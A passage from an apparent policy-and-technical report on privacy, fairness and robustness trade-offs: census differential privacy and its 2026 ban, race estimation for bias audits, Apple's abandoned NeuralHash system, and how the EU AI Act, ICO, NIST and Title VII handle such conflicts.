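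Which model ranks first depends on how much weight each score gets. Deniz and colleagues ranked the models with equal weights and then under 10,000 random sets of weights. On average, about 89% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The top of the ranking was less stable: eight different models came first at least once, and on average two-thirds of the original top five stayed in the top five. With weights chosen for particular uses, GPT-4o ranked first of 15 for open research and fourteenth for writing code.

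### What a refusal rate measures

Many scores for language models are refusal rates, the share of a list of sensitive requests that a model declines. These scores are labelled "privacy" and "fairness", but they measure something different from the classifier metrics with the same names.

A privacy budget limits leakage whatever an attacker tries, while a refusal rate measures only how a model responds to one list of questions. The Mistral model that refused every direct request still had a serious leak, because it completed email addresses. Membership inference tests cover only known attacks, but they do measure actual leakage.

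Unlike group fairness measures, a refusal rate does not compare how a model treats different groups of people. A model that declines every request to rank ethnic groups by intelligence would score 100% on fairness awareness but could still mark essays in African-American English more harshly than others. aiXamine's fairness score is closer to group fairness measures, because one of its tests checks whether income predictions depend on race, sex or age.

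Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything is useless but scores perfectly on privacy awareness and fairness awareness, just as a lender that approves everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. Any gain in refusals, including those from SPIN, therefore needs a matching test on harmless requests.

CrossRiskEval tests two versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, one of them trained with DP-SGD at a privacy budget of ε = 8. The private version failed to refuse 72% of prejudiced questions, compared with 54% for the ordinary one, and 85% of harmful instructions, compared with 73%. This suggests that private training can also make a language model less likely to refuse such requests.

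The evidence is weak, however, because the study used a program to detect refusals, and the program seems to misread some models. It scored the original Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, as refusing 80% of harmless requests but only 31% of harmful ones. Its scores for the model trained on court judgments are similarly implausible, at 80% and 27%.

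## Evidence from deployed systems

The Census Bureau applied differential privacy, which adds random noise, to the records of 331 million people in the 2020 United States census. Minority residents had much to lose whether or not the Bureau added noise. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person. In 1990, 2000 and 2010 it protected people by swapping the records of similar households in nearby places. It changed its method after internal tests on the 2010 data. Bureau staff could re-identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial datasets, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

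Ruggles and Van Riper disputed that figure in 2022, arguing that random guessing would produce many of the same matches, because most people on a block share a race and many share an age. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist at the time of the 2020 census, and colleagues responded in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They looked at people whose characteristics were unusual for their block, where guessing the most common answer fails. An attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million of them. The case for stronger protection was therefore strongest for people in a local minority.

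### How the Bureau added noise to the counts

The Bureau used a method called the TopDown Algorithm for the data that states use to draw voting districts. It works as follows.

1. Count the people in each area, for six levels of area from the nation down to the census block. At each level the most detailed table has 2,016 cells, one for every combination of 63 racial categories, Hispanic origin, voting age and eight types of residence.
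2. Add random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to the counts. Some small counts become negative.
3. Starting with the nation, find the set of whole numbers, none below zero, that fits the noisy counts best. Then do the same for the states, making them add up to the nation, and continue down to the blocks.

The Bureau left a few figures exact, including each state's total population, which decides how many seats the state has in Congress.

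The Bureau tracked the budget in a unit called ρ, which adds up across tables and converts into ε at the end. The final budget for data on people was ρ = 2.56. For a table that counts each person once, the variance of the noise is 1 divided by the table's ρ. The last column below shows the least noise possible at each level, if the Bureau had used the level's whole share on one table. The real noise was larger because the Bureau divided each share among several tables.

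| Level | Share of the budget | Average population | Least possible noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 331 million | 3.9 people |
| State | 35.1% | 6.5 million | 1.1 people |
| County | 10.9% | 105,000 | 1.9 people |
| Tract | 16.8% | 4,000 | 1.5 people |
| Group of blocks | 30.6% | about a thousand | 1.1 people |
| Block | 4.0% | 40 | 3.1 people |

An error of three people is trivial for a county but large for a block of 40, or for the six Korean residents of a small town. The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but step 3 introduces a bias. Suppose a hundred blocks have no Korean residents, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.1. If the algorithm replaced negative counts with zero, it would report an average of about 1.2 Korean residents per block, or 124 in total. Because the blocks must add up to the total for the larger area, the algorithm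 would then have to subtract 124 people from blocks where Korean residents do live. The Bureau's fitting method is more refined, but the floor at zero still pushes counts in the same direction.

### How the budget tripled

The Bureau published test versions of the 2010 data, processed with the new method, so that users could compare them with the original tables. Many users objected. Data & Society (2019), a research institute, reported that Bureau employees often could not yet answer important operational questions, and that many users found the idea of a mathematical trade-off between accuracy and privacy deeply unsettling. Tribal governments and rural demographers, among others, found large errors in the data for small places.

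The Bureau responded by raising ε and by giving tribal areas their own branch in the hierarchy, so that their figures no longer came from what remained of a county's total.

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Larger of two tests, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

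The Bureau also required the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area of at least 500 people to be within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. It set this accuracy target jointly with the privacy level, but the target protected the largest group in each area, so the data could pass even if a smaller group had a much larger relative error.

### What Kenny and colleagues measured

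Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, compared the original 2010 counts with the Census Bureau's test versions. They totalled the counts by voting precinct and used a computer to draw many possible district maps from each version.

Kenny and colleagues found that the Census Bureau's privacy algorithm systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They suggested that this was partly because the Bureau prioritized accuracy for the largest group in each area. As a result of these errors, districts with equal populations in the noisy data had unequal populations in the original data. Courts expect a state's congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the method would probably violate the "one person, one vote" standard as courts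 now interpret it.

They also predicted individual voters' race from their names and addresses, and the predictions were as accurate with the noisy data as with the original. This seemed to suggest that the noise reduced accuracy and added little privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Someone who knows that a neighbourhood is 90% Black can guess a resident's race whether or not that resident filled in the census form. Differential privacy limits only what an attacker learns from the person's own record.

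In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) ran the algorithm on reconstructed records for Texas and found the effect on voting districts less worrying. Districts still had tolerably equal populations, and analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which plaintiffs need to show in cases under the Voting Rights Act. Errors partly cancel when a district contains thousands of blocks, and giving tiny precincts less weight removes much of the remaining error.

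The comparison with the 2010 data is also weak because the Bureau had already applied swapping to the published 2010 counts, so they were not the true counts. The Bureau cannot release the unprotected data and takes a census only once a decade, so outside researchers have no matched control as they would in a laboratory experiment. In 2023 the Bureau published the noisy counts from step 2, before the fitting. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) used these counts and found that the final method was about as accurate as swapping. Its errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but they could be substantial in places with few people.

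The Census Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents. In a town with 1,000 Hispanic residents, a 5% undercount is about 50 people, far more than the noise added for privacy is likely to remove. But the undercount doesn't show in the published tables, while the noise produced some obviously wrong results. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the data placed 14 people in a bend of the Chicago River.

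Adding noise by a published method has an advantage over swapping, whose details the Bureau kept secret. According to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020), analysts who know how the noise was generated can account for the noise in their statistical models and get correct margins of error. The fitting in step 3 makes this much harder, which is one reason the release of the raw noisy counts mattered.

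### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, and 16 other states supported it. A federal court let the Bureau continue, as Research Live's *Census Bureau weighs up publishing less granular data* reported. The case ended without a ruling on whether the method was lawful. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), published by Michigan Public, says the case was dropped. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* says the court dismissed it "without prejudice", which leaves a plaintiff free to sue again. States then drew their maps with the noisy data.

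America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 census results. Three judges ruled that it had missed the deadline, and the group refiled its case. It argued that the noise added to protect privacy favoured urban, Democratic-leaning areas. However, the National Conference of State Legislatures had found in November 2025 that the noise tended to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, according to The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). Ruling out negative counts would have this effect, because sparsely populated places have many small counts.

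### The 2026 ban on noise

In 2025 the Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy again. Its staff compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and swapping, against seven principles, such as whether the risk of disclosure can be measured. According to the Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, they agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was the best protection for block population counts. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives that September, H.R. 5156, would end the Bureau's use of differential privacy six months after becoming law.

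On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce acted without Congress by signing the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that bans adding noise to any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The preferred method is now coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or combining groups. Suppression, which means withholding a figure, is a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering swapping and synthetic data.

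Suppose a county of 600 people has 560 white, 37 Hispanic and 3 Asian residents. Under the permitted methods, the Bureau can withhold the 3, but anyone could then recover it by subtracting the other two figures from the total. It therefore has to withhold the 37 as well or combine the two groups into "40 others". If it could add noise, it could publish something like 558, 36 and 5. The permitted methods keep the published figures exact but remove the separate counts for both minorities.

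Rounding does not give differential privacy either. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest 5, it publishes 12 people as 10 and 13 people as 15. Someone who knows about 12 of the residents can tell from the published figure whether there is a thirteenth. Adding one person changes the probability of publishing 15 from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows. Desfontaines argues more generally in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that banning a tool does not remove the trade-off it was meant to manage.

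The Bureau expects to publish less about small areas and small groups. At a conference in August, an official said small populations are "historically the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance," according to notes quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Officials there defended the ban on noise by saying that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They also said that the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the Bureau offered anecdotes but no research to support its claim that the changes are hard to explain. The last redistricting data without noise date from 1980 and had less detail on race and no count of people old enough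 to vote.

Abowd and colleagues had tested this alternative in a 2023 paper. Swapping with similar accuracy failed to protect people, and the forms of suppression that gave partial protection made the data useless for drawing districts under the Voting Rights Act. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find the coarsened data unusable. The Bureau plans to release test data in mid-2027, so nobody can yet measure the loss of accuracy for each group.

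The census deployment showed how people respond to a privacy method in use, which a laboratory experiment could not have shown. A researcher who finds that ε = 1 harms a small group can report the result and try ε = 8. In the census, the people affected forced a threefold increase in ε, and a later government abolished the method altogether, partly because users did not trust it. Laboratory experiments are much better for finding the cause of a harm, however. The Census Bureau changed the algorithm, privacy budget and geography together, so the published data alone cannot show which change helped tribal areas.

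### Checking for bias without data on race

In September 2026 the Bureau went further and proposed dropping all questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Its stated reason, in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), is that the count should be "colorblind". Civil rights advocates warn that the change would weaken enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Comments closed on October 13, and the rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy* (Graves and Santos, 2026) urged the government to abandon it. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions.

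An organisation that doesn't know people's race, sex or disability cannot compare how it treats different groups. Privacy rules in the United States and Europe often restrict that information, and European law limits the use of sensitive data to test for bias.

*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines this obstacle in the US government. In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equally. The study covered the agencies that process the most claims from the public, and every agency that filed an "equity action plan" under the order. Hardly anyone objected in principle to the assessments on privacy grounds, but major agencies did not hold the data they needed. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the sharing of personal records between agencies, so an agency may not be able to get a record of someone's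 race from another agency that has it. The Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to add a question to a form.

Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture had staff record a person's race by appearance if the person had not stated it. This is less accurate than a voluntary question and worse for privacy, because the person has no say in the answer. The study covers plans and legal barriers, so it does not show how much discrimination went undetected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement but left the legal barriers in place.

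### Estimating race from names and addresses

Agencies and companies can often avoid the obstacle by estimating race. The usual method combines two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of people with each surname and the other that of each neighbourhood. For a person with surname s in neighbourhood g,

P(race | s, g) is proportional to P(race | s) · P(race | g) / P(race).

Suppose 30% of people with a person's surname are Black, as are 60% of people in their neighbourhood and 12% of people in the country. The score for "Black" is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.12 = 1.5, and the score for "not Black" is 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.88 = 0.32. The estimated probability that the person is Black is 1.5 / 1.82, or 82%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

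Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or use it to choose whom to audit, but the researchers estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range is wide because they used two estimators, one of which tends to understate the gap and the other to overstate it when race is uncertain. They also checked the estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race.

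Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. Selecting audits to find the most unpaid tax would not have raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers, but selecting them to minimise audits that find nothing would have. The disparity therefore came partly from what the IRS chose to optimise. Withholding race from the algorithm did not make it fair and made the disparity hard to see.

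An organisation can also protect privacy while it measures bias. In January 2023, to settle a case about discrimination in housing adverts, Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to control who sees them. Its system estimates the race of an advert's audience from names, locations and census statistics, adds differentially private noise to the totals, and adjusts delivery when the audience differs too much from the people eligible to see the advert. Meta had to reduce this difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and for 81% by estimated race. The noise limits such a system only when the groups are small, because an error of 10 people is 1 percentage point in an audience of 1,000 but 20 points in an audience of 50.

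Both methods depend on census counts. Auditors could keep using these counts after noise was added for privacy, because a 2021 study found that the noisy counts predict race as well as the original ones. In this case the noise did little harm to the measurement of fairness. The alternatives may do more harm, since coarser neighbourhood data would make the estimates less precise and a census without race questions would leave auditors with increasingly outdated tables.

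### A private design that exposed a model to attack

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. To avoid scanning everyone's pictures on its servers, Apple planned to do the matching on users' phones. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each picture to a short code, and the phone would compare that code with an encrypted list of codes for the known images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 pictures matched.

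The design required a copy of the network on every phone. Apple had already shipped one in its operating system, though it was not in use for this purpose. Within weeks, a developer extracted it, and others used it to make innocent pictures with the same code as a different image. An attacker could send such pictures to make the recipient look guilty. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, also changed pictures slightly so that their codes no longer matched.

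Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, secret network on its servers would check every match before a person reviewed it. That check would have stopped most false accusations, but it could not have caught pictures altered to escape detection, because the server would check only pictures that had matched on the phone. Moving the first check to the server would have hidden its network from attackers, but it would also have required Apple to inspect every user's photographs. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without ever switching the system on.

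## What laws and standards ask for now

The Census Bureau had to weigh privacy against accuracy for small groups, and Apple had to weigh privacy against resistance to attack. Neither had a legal rule for doing so. A law or standard helps in such cases if it covers the properties involved, sets a numerical requirement for each, and addresses conflicts between them. The table applies these tests to four sets of texts: the European Union's AI Act of 2024; guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law; two publications by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment.

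| Text | What it covers | Number | Rule for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Fairness, through the data | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, and attacks that extract data | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 9 | All the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The company sets its own | Consider interactions and find an "appropriate balance" |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Fairness and privacy | None | Companies may use sensitive data against bias, on six conditions |
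| ICO guidance on AI | Privacy, fairness and security | None | Assess, justify, record and review each trade-off |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | All three properties | None | Decide by context, openly and with reasons |
| NIST guide to differential privacy | Privacy | No required ε | A warning about small groups |
| Title VII | Fairness in employment | None in the statute | Employers must adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves them as well |

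None of these texts sets a numerical limit on leakage, robustness or the gap between groups. Most of their rules for conflicts concern how to reach a decision, not what to decide.

### Data, accuracy and robustness in the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main technical duties on high-risk systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or safety components of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 10* sets duties that bear on fairness, *Article 15* on robustness and *Article 9* on conflicts between requirements.

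Article 10 governs training and testing data. The provider must look for biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

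A provider could meet these duties and still have a defence that harms a small group. In Demelius and colleagues' test on employment data, private training widened the equalised odds gap between people with and without difficulty seeing. The harm came from the training method, so checking the data alone would have missed it. Annex IV partly addresses this by requiring the provider to document accuracy for specific groups. But the accuracy gap did not widen in this test, so the provider would also have needed to report error rates for each group.

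The article's requirements can conflict with each other. Removing outliers can help clean errors from a dataset, but Duddu and colleagues found in their survey that it can also delete records from minorities, which makes the data less representative.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. The Act does not specify how to measure appropriate levels, but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

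The EU AI Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It treats resistance to deliberately altered inputs and poisoned data, which engineers call adversarial robustness, as part of cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty also covers "confidentiality attacks", which Article 15 does not define but which most likely include membership inference and model inversion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models.

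Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers altered inputs and confidentiality attacks in the same sentence, but a defence against one can make the other worse. In Song and colleagues' tests, adversarial training usually made membership inference easier. The article requires measures against both threats "where appropriate" and has no rule for a measure that reduces one and increases the other.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and linked it to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This does not cover accuracy, or robustness in the AI Act's narrow sense.

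### What "appropriate balance" requires

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and to take measures against them. Under Article 9(4), the provider must consider how the requirements for high-risk systems interact when applied together, and must find "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. The Act gives no formula for this balance, but other paragraphs of Article 9 limit the provider's choice.

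- **Acceptable risk.** The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. A provider therefore cannot excuse an unacceptable leak of personal data by pointing to a very small accuracy gap.
- **Technical feasibility.** The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. If better tuning would narrow a gap at no cost to other properties, as it did for the private model on Compas, the provider would struggle to defend the untuned model.
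- **Thresholds fixed in advance.** The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. This makes it harder to test six fairness measures and report the most flattering one.

The provider still chooses the metrics and the thresholds. Suppose two companies sell the same hiring model. An attacker can identify 4% of its training records at a low false-positive rate, and its accuracy gap is 6 points. Before testing, the first company set limits of 5% and 8 points, and the second set limits of 2% and 5 points. The model passes for the first company and fails for the second. Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose, so an authority could object to the first company's limits, but the Act contains no figures to compare them with.

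Article 9(4) also covers only part of privacy. It concerns the balance among the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, while the main European privacy rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from a few provisions such as Article 4a, so a provider cannot use the "appropriate balance" to justify breaking the GDPR for the sake of fairness or robustness.

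### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider that does not know people's ethnicity cannot measure the gap between ethnic groups, a problem US agencies also faced. The GDPR generally bans processing "special categories" of data: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A company cannot easily avoid the ban by guessing ethnicity from surnames, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban can also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

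As an exception, Article 4a, added by Regulation 2026/1744, lets a provider of a high-risk system use special categories of data as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. The provider must follow the GDPR and also meet six conditions.

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
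3. The provider secures the data, controls and documents access strictly, and admits only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality.
4. The provider does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

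The first condition affects the choice of fairness method. RaCO-DP needs each person's group label, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt needs no group labels. A regulator could ask why a provider did not first try a method that works without them. Such a method can reduce harm without sensitive data, but the provider still needs some labels to check whether it worked.

The second condition can recreate the conflict between privacy and fairness in the bias test. Article 4a does not mention differential privacy, but a provider might use it as a state-of-the-art measure. Suppose the provider tests its system on 1,000 applicants, 30 of them from a minority, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 people to each group's count of approvals. The typical error is 10 percentage points in the minority's approval rate and 0.3 points in everyone else's. The noise would hide most gaps that the test was meant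 to find. Strict access controls, which the third condition requires anyway, protect the data without adding noise to the result.

Under the fourth condition, a hospital that finds its diagnostic model worse for one ethnic group cannot send the supplier the patient records that prove it. It could send totals for each group, as long as nobody can be identified from them. Totals may be enough to detect a bias, but the supplier, which can retrain the model, may need individual records to correct it.

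Deletion under the fifth condition removes the dataset but not what the model has memorised, and Chang and Shokri found that fairness constraints can increase leakage most for the disadvantaged group. Once the labels are deleted, the provider also cannot use them to repeat the test after it updates the model, although Article 9 requires it to keep managing risk.

### Who may use Article 4a

The exception replaced Article 10(5) of the original Act, which let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. The new article keeps the strict necessity standard and the safeguards, but extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For these newly covered groups, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's preamble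 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

The move also changed the timing. Article 10(5) would have taken effect with the duties for high-risk systems, which the same regulation postponed. Article 4a is one of the Act's general provisions, so providers can already use it to prepare.

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) assessed the Commission's proposal before the change. It came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies supported a wider exception in principle. They reasoned that processing sensitive data creates extra risks for the people it describes, but that undetected bias may harm everyone the system is later used to assess. They asked for tighter limits, and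 lawmakers adopted several of them.

| Advice, January 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary", which the proposal had weakened to "necessary" | Adopted for everyone the article covers |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow the exception only where the possible harm from bias is serious enough | Partly adopted: the text lists the kinds of harm but has no explicit test of seriousness |
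| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify it | One example, on permits and licences |
| Clarify whether these companies must look for bias or merely may | They have no duty under this paragraph |

A company whose system is not high-risk may collect ethnicity data to test for bias, but Article 4a gives it no reason to take on the cost and legal risk. The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing. The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an EDPB legal officer told a 2026 conference that the guidelines would cover bias detection.

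### The missing standards and the new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail that the Act lacks. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

Only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, is in place. The European standards bodies announced it in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard written to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the company's internal procedures and responsibilities. Compliance with such a standard shows how a company works, but it is not evidence that a particular model leaks little private information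 or treats groups equally.

The standards that could contain such tests are still in development. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written while the quality standard was a draft, lists separate work on risk management, on data governance, and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which match Articles 9, 10 and 15. If the drafters of each standard set limits independently, they could require levels of robustness and fairness that no accurate model can reach together. The risk management standard is the natural place to prevent this, because Article 9(4) already requires providers to consider how the requirements interact.

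Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time. The EDPB and EDPS had accepted that some reasons for a delay might be at least partly objective, but worried about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast.

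Systems already on the market before these dates can stay outside the high-risk duties unless the provider significantly changes their design, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage improvements, because retraining an old credit model with DP-SGD or adversarial training might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act, while leaving a model that leaks training data alone would not.

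### The UK approach: justify each trade-off

The ICO deals with trade-offs more directly than the AI Act does. Its guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020 and revised in March 2023, discusses conflicts such as those between privacy and accuracy and between accuracy and avoiding discrimination. An organisation should take these steps:

1. Identify the trade-offs when it designs or buys a system, and assess their effect on people.
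2. Look for technical methods that reduce the need for a trade-off, and use those that take a proportionate amount of money and effort.
3. Set clear criteria for the final decision, name who is accountable for it, and have someone independent approve it.
4. Explain the trade-off, where appropriate, to the people affected or to staff who review the system's decisions.
5. Review the decision regularly, in the light of new techniques and the views of the people affected.

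The organisation should document all this well enough for an auditor to check. The second step matters most when a conflict comes from poor methods. A company that found a 36-point gap between two groups after private training would have to try larger batches, better tuning or a different clipping method before it accepted the gap as an unavoidable effect of privacy.

The ICO suggests mathematical methods, such as differential privacy, where an organisation can measure both sides of a trade-off. Where it cannot, it has to explain its assumptions about how much each goal matters in that setting. The guidance sets no minimum for any property, so two careful companies could again reach different answers. A company that buys its system must evaluate the seller's trade-offs before the purchase, so it cannot blame the seller later.

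The UK also has a simpler rule on sensitive data. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, as long as they do not use it to make decisions about particular people. The use must still be necessary, and people can require an organisation to stop using their data this way. The ICO put its AI guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025.

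### NIST's framework and its test of privacy claims

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes a trustworthy system as valid, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, "privacy-enhanced" and fair, "with harmful bias managed". It calls for organisations to evaluate security, privacy and fairness separately and to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

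The NIST framework comes closer than the other texts to describing the conflict between privacy and fairness. It warns that when data are sparse, methods that protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. This matches the evidence from DP-SGD, where the harm was greatest for small groups. NIST adds that measuring a trade-off does not settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It says an organisation using AI should resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify the result.

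The NIST AI Risk Management Framework describes fairly what measurements can do, but it sets no minimum that a developer must meet. An organisation could accept much lower accuracy for a minority group, publish its reasons and still follow the framework. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

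NIST's guide to evaluating differential privacy guarantees, completed in March 2025, helps buyers and auditors judge whether a claim such as "this product is differentially private" means anything. It arranges the questions to ask in a pyramid, where each layer depends on those below it.

- At the top are the strength of the guarantee, chiefly ε, and the unit of privacy, such as one event or everything one user contributes.
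- In the middle are the algorithm, its correct implementation, and the accuracy and bias of its results.
- At the bottom are security, access control and the way the organisation collects data. A correct ε protects nobody if a thief can copy the original records.

This approach would expose several misleading claims. For example, a face-recognition company might advertise a small ε that covers each photograph but not each person. An auditor who checked the unit of privacy would find how much weaker the guarantee is for a person. The guide also warns that noise can introduce bias and harm small groups more than large ones. A buyer who follows it would check accuracy by group as well as ε, but would have to decide on their own how much accuracy to give up.

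### A rule that compares alternatives

Unlike the rules that require a balance, Title VII bans employment practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another without good reason. This is the doctrine of disparate impact. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, a case about a hiring model would run as follows.

1. An applicant shows that the model disadvantages a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
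2. The employer then has to show that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's legitimate needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a hiring model classifies 80% of candidates correctly and selects 50% of men and 30% of women. A second model, trained on the same data, is equally accurate and selects 50% of men and 42% of women, so the first model is not on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and equal selection. An employer that knew of the second model and kept the first would probably lose at step 3.

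The statute sets no numerical threshold, but guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 included a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Women's rate is 60% of men's under the first model and 84% under the second.

This kind of comparison reveals unfairness caused by poor training. Separate tuning made Demelius and colleagues' private Compas model both more accurate and fairer at the same ε. Compas concerns criminal justice, not hiring, but an employer in the same position would have had a fairer and more accurate alternative. The comparison helps much less with their digit classifier, where even the best alternative left a large gap.

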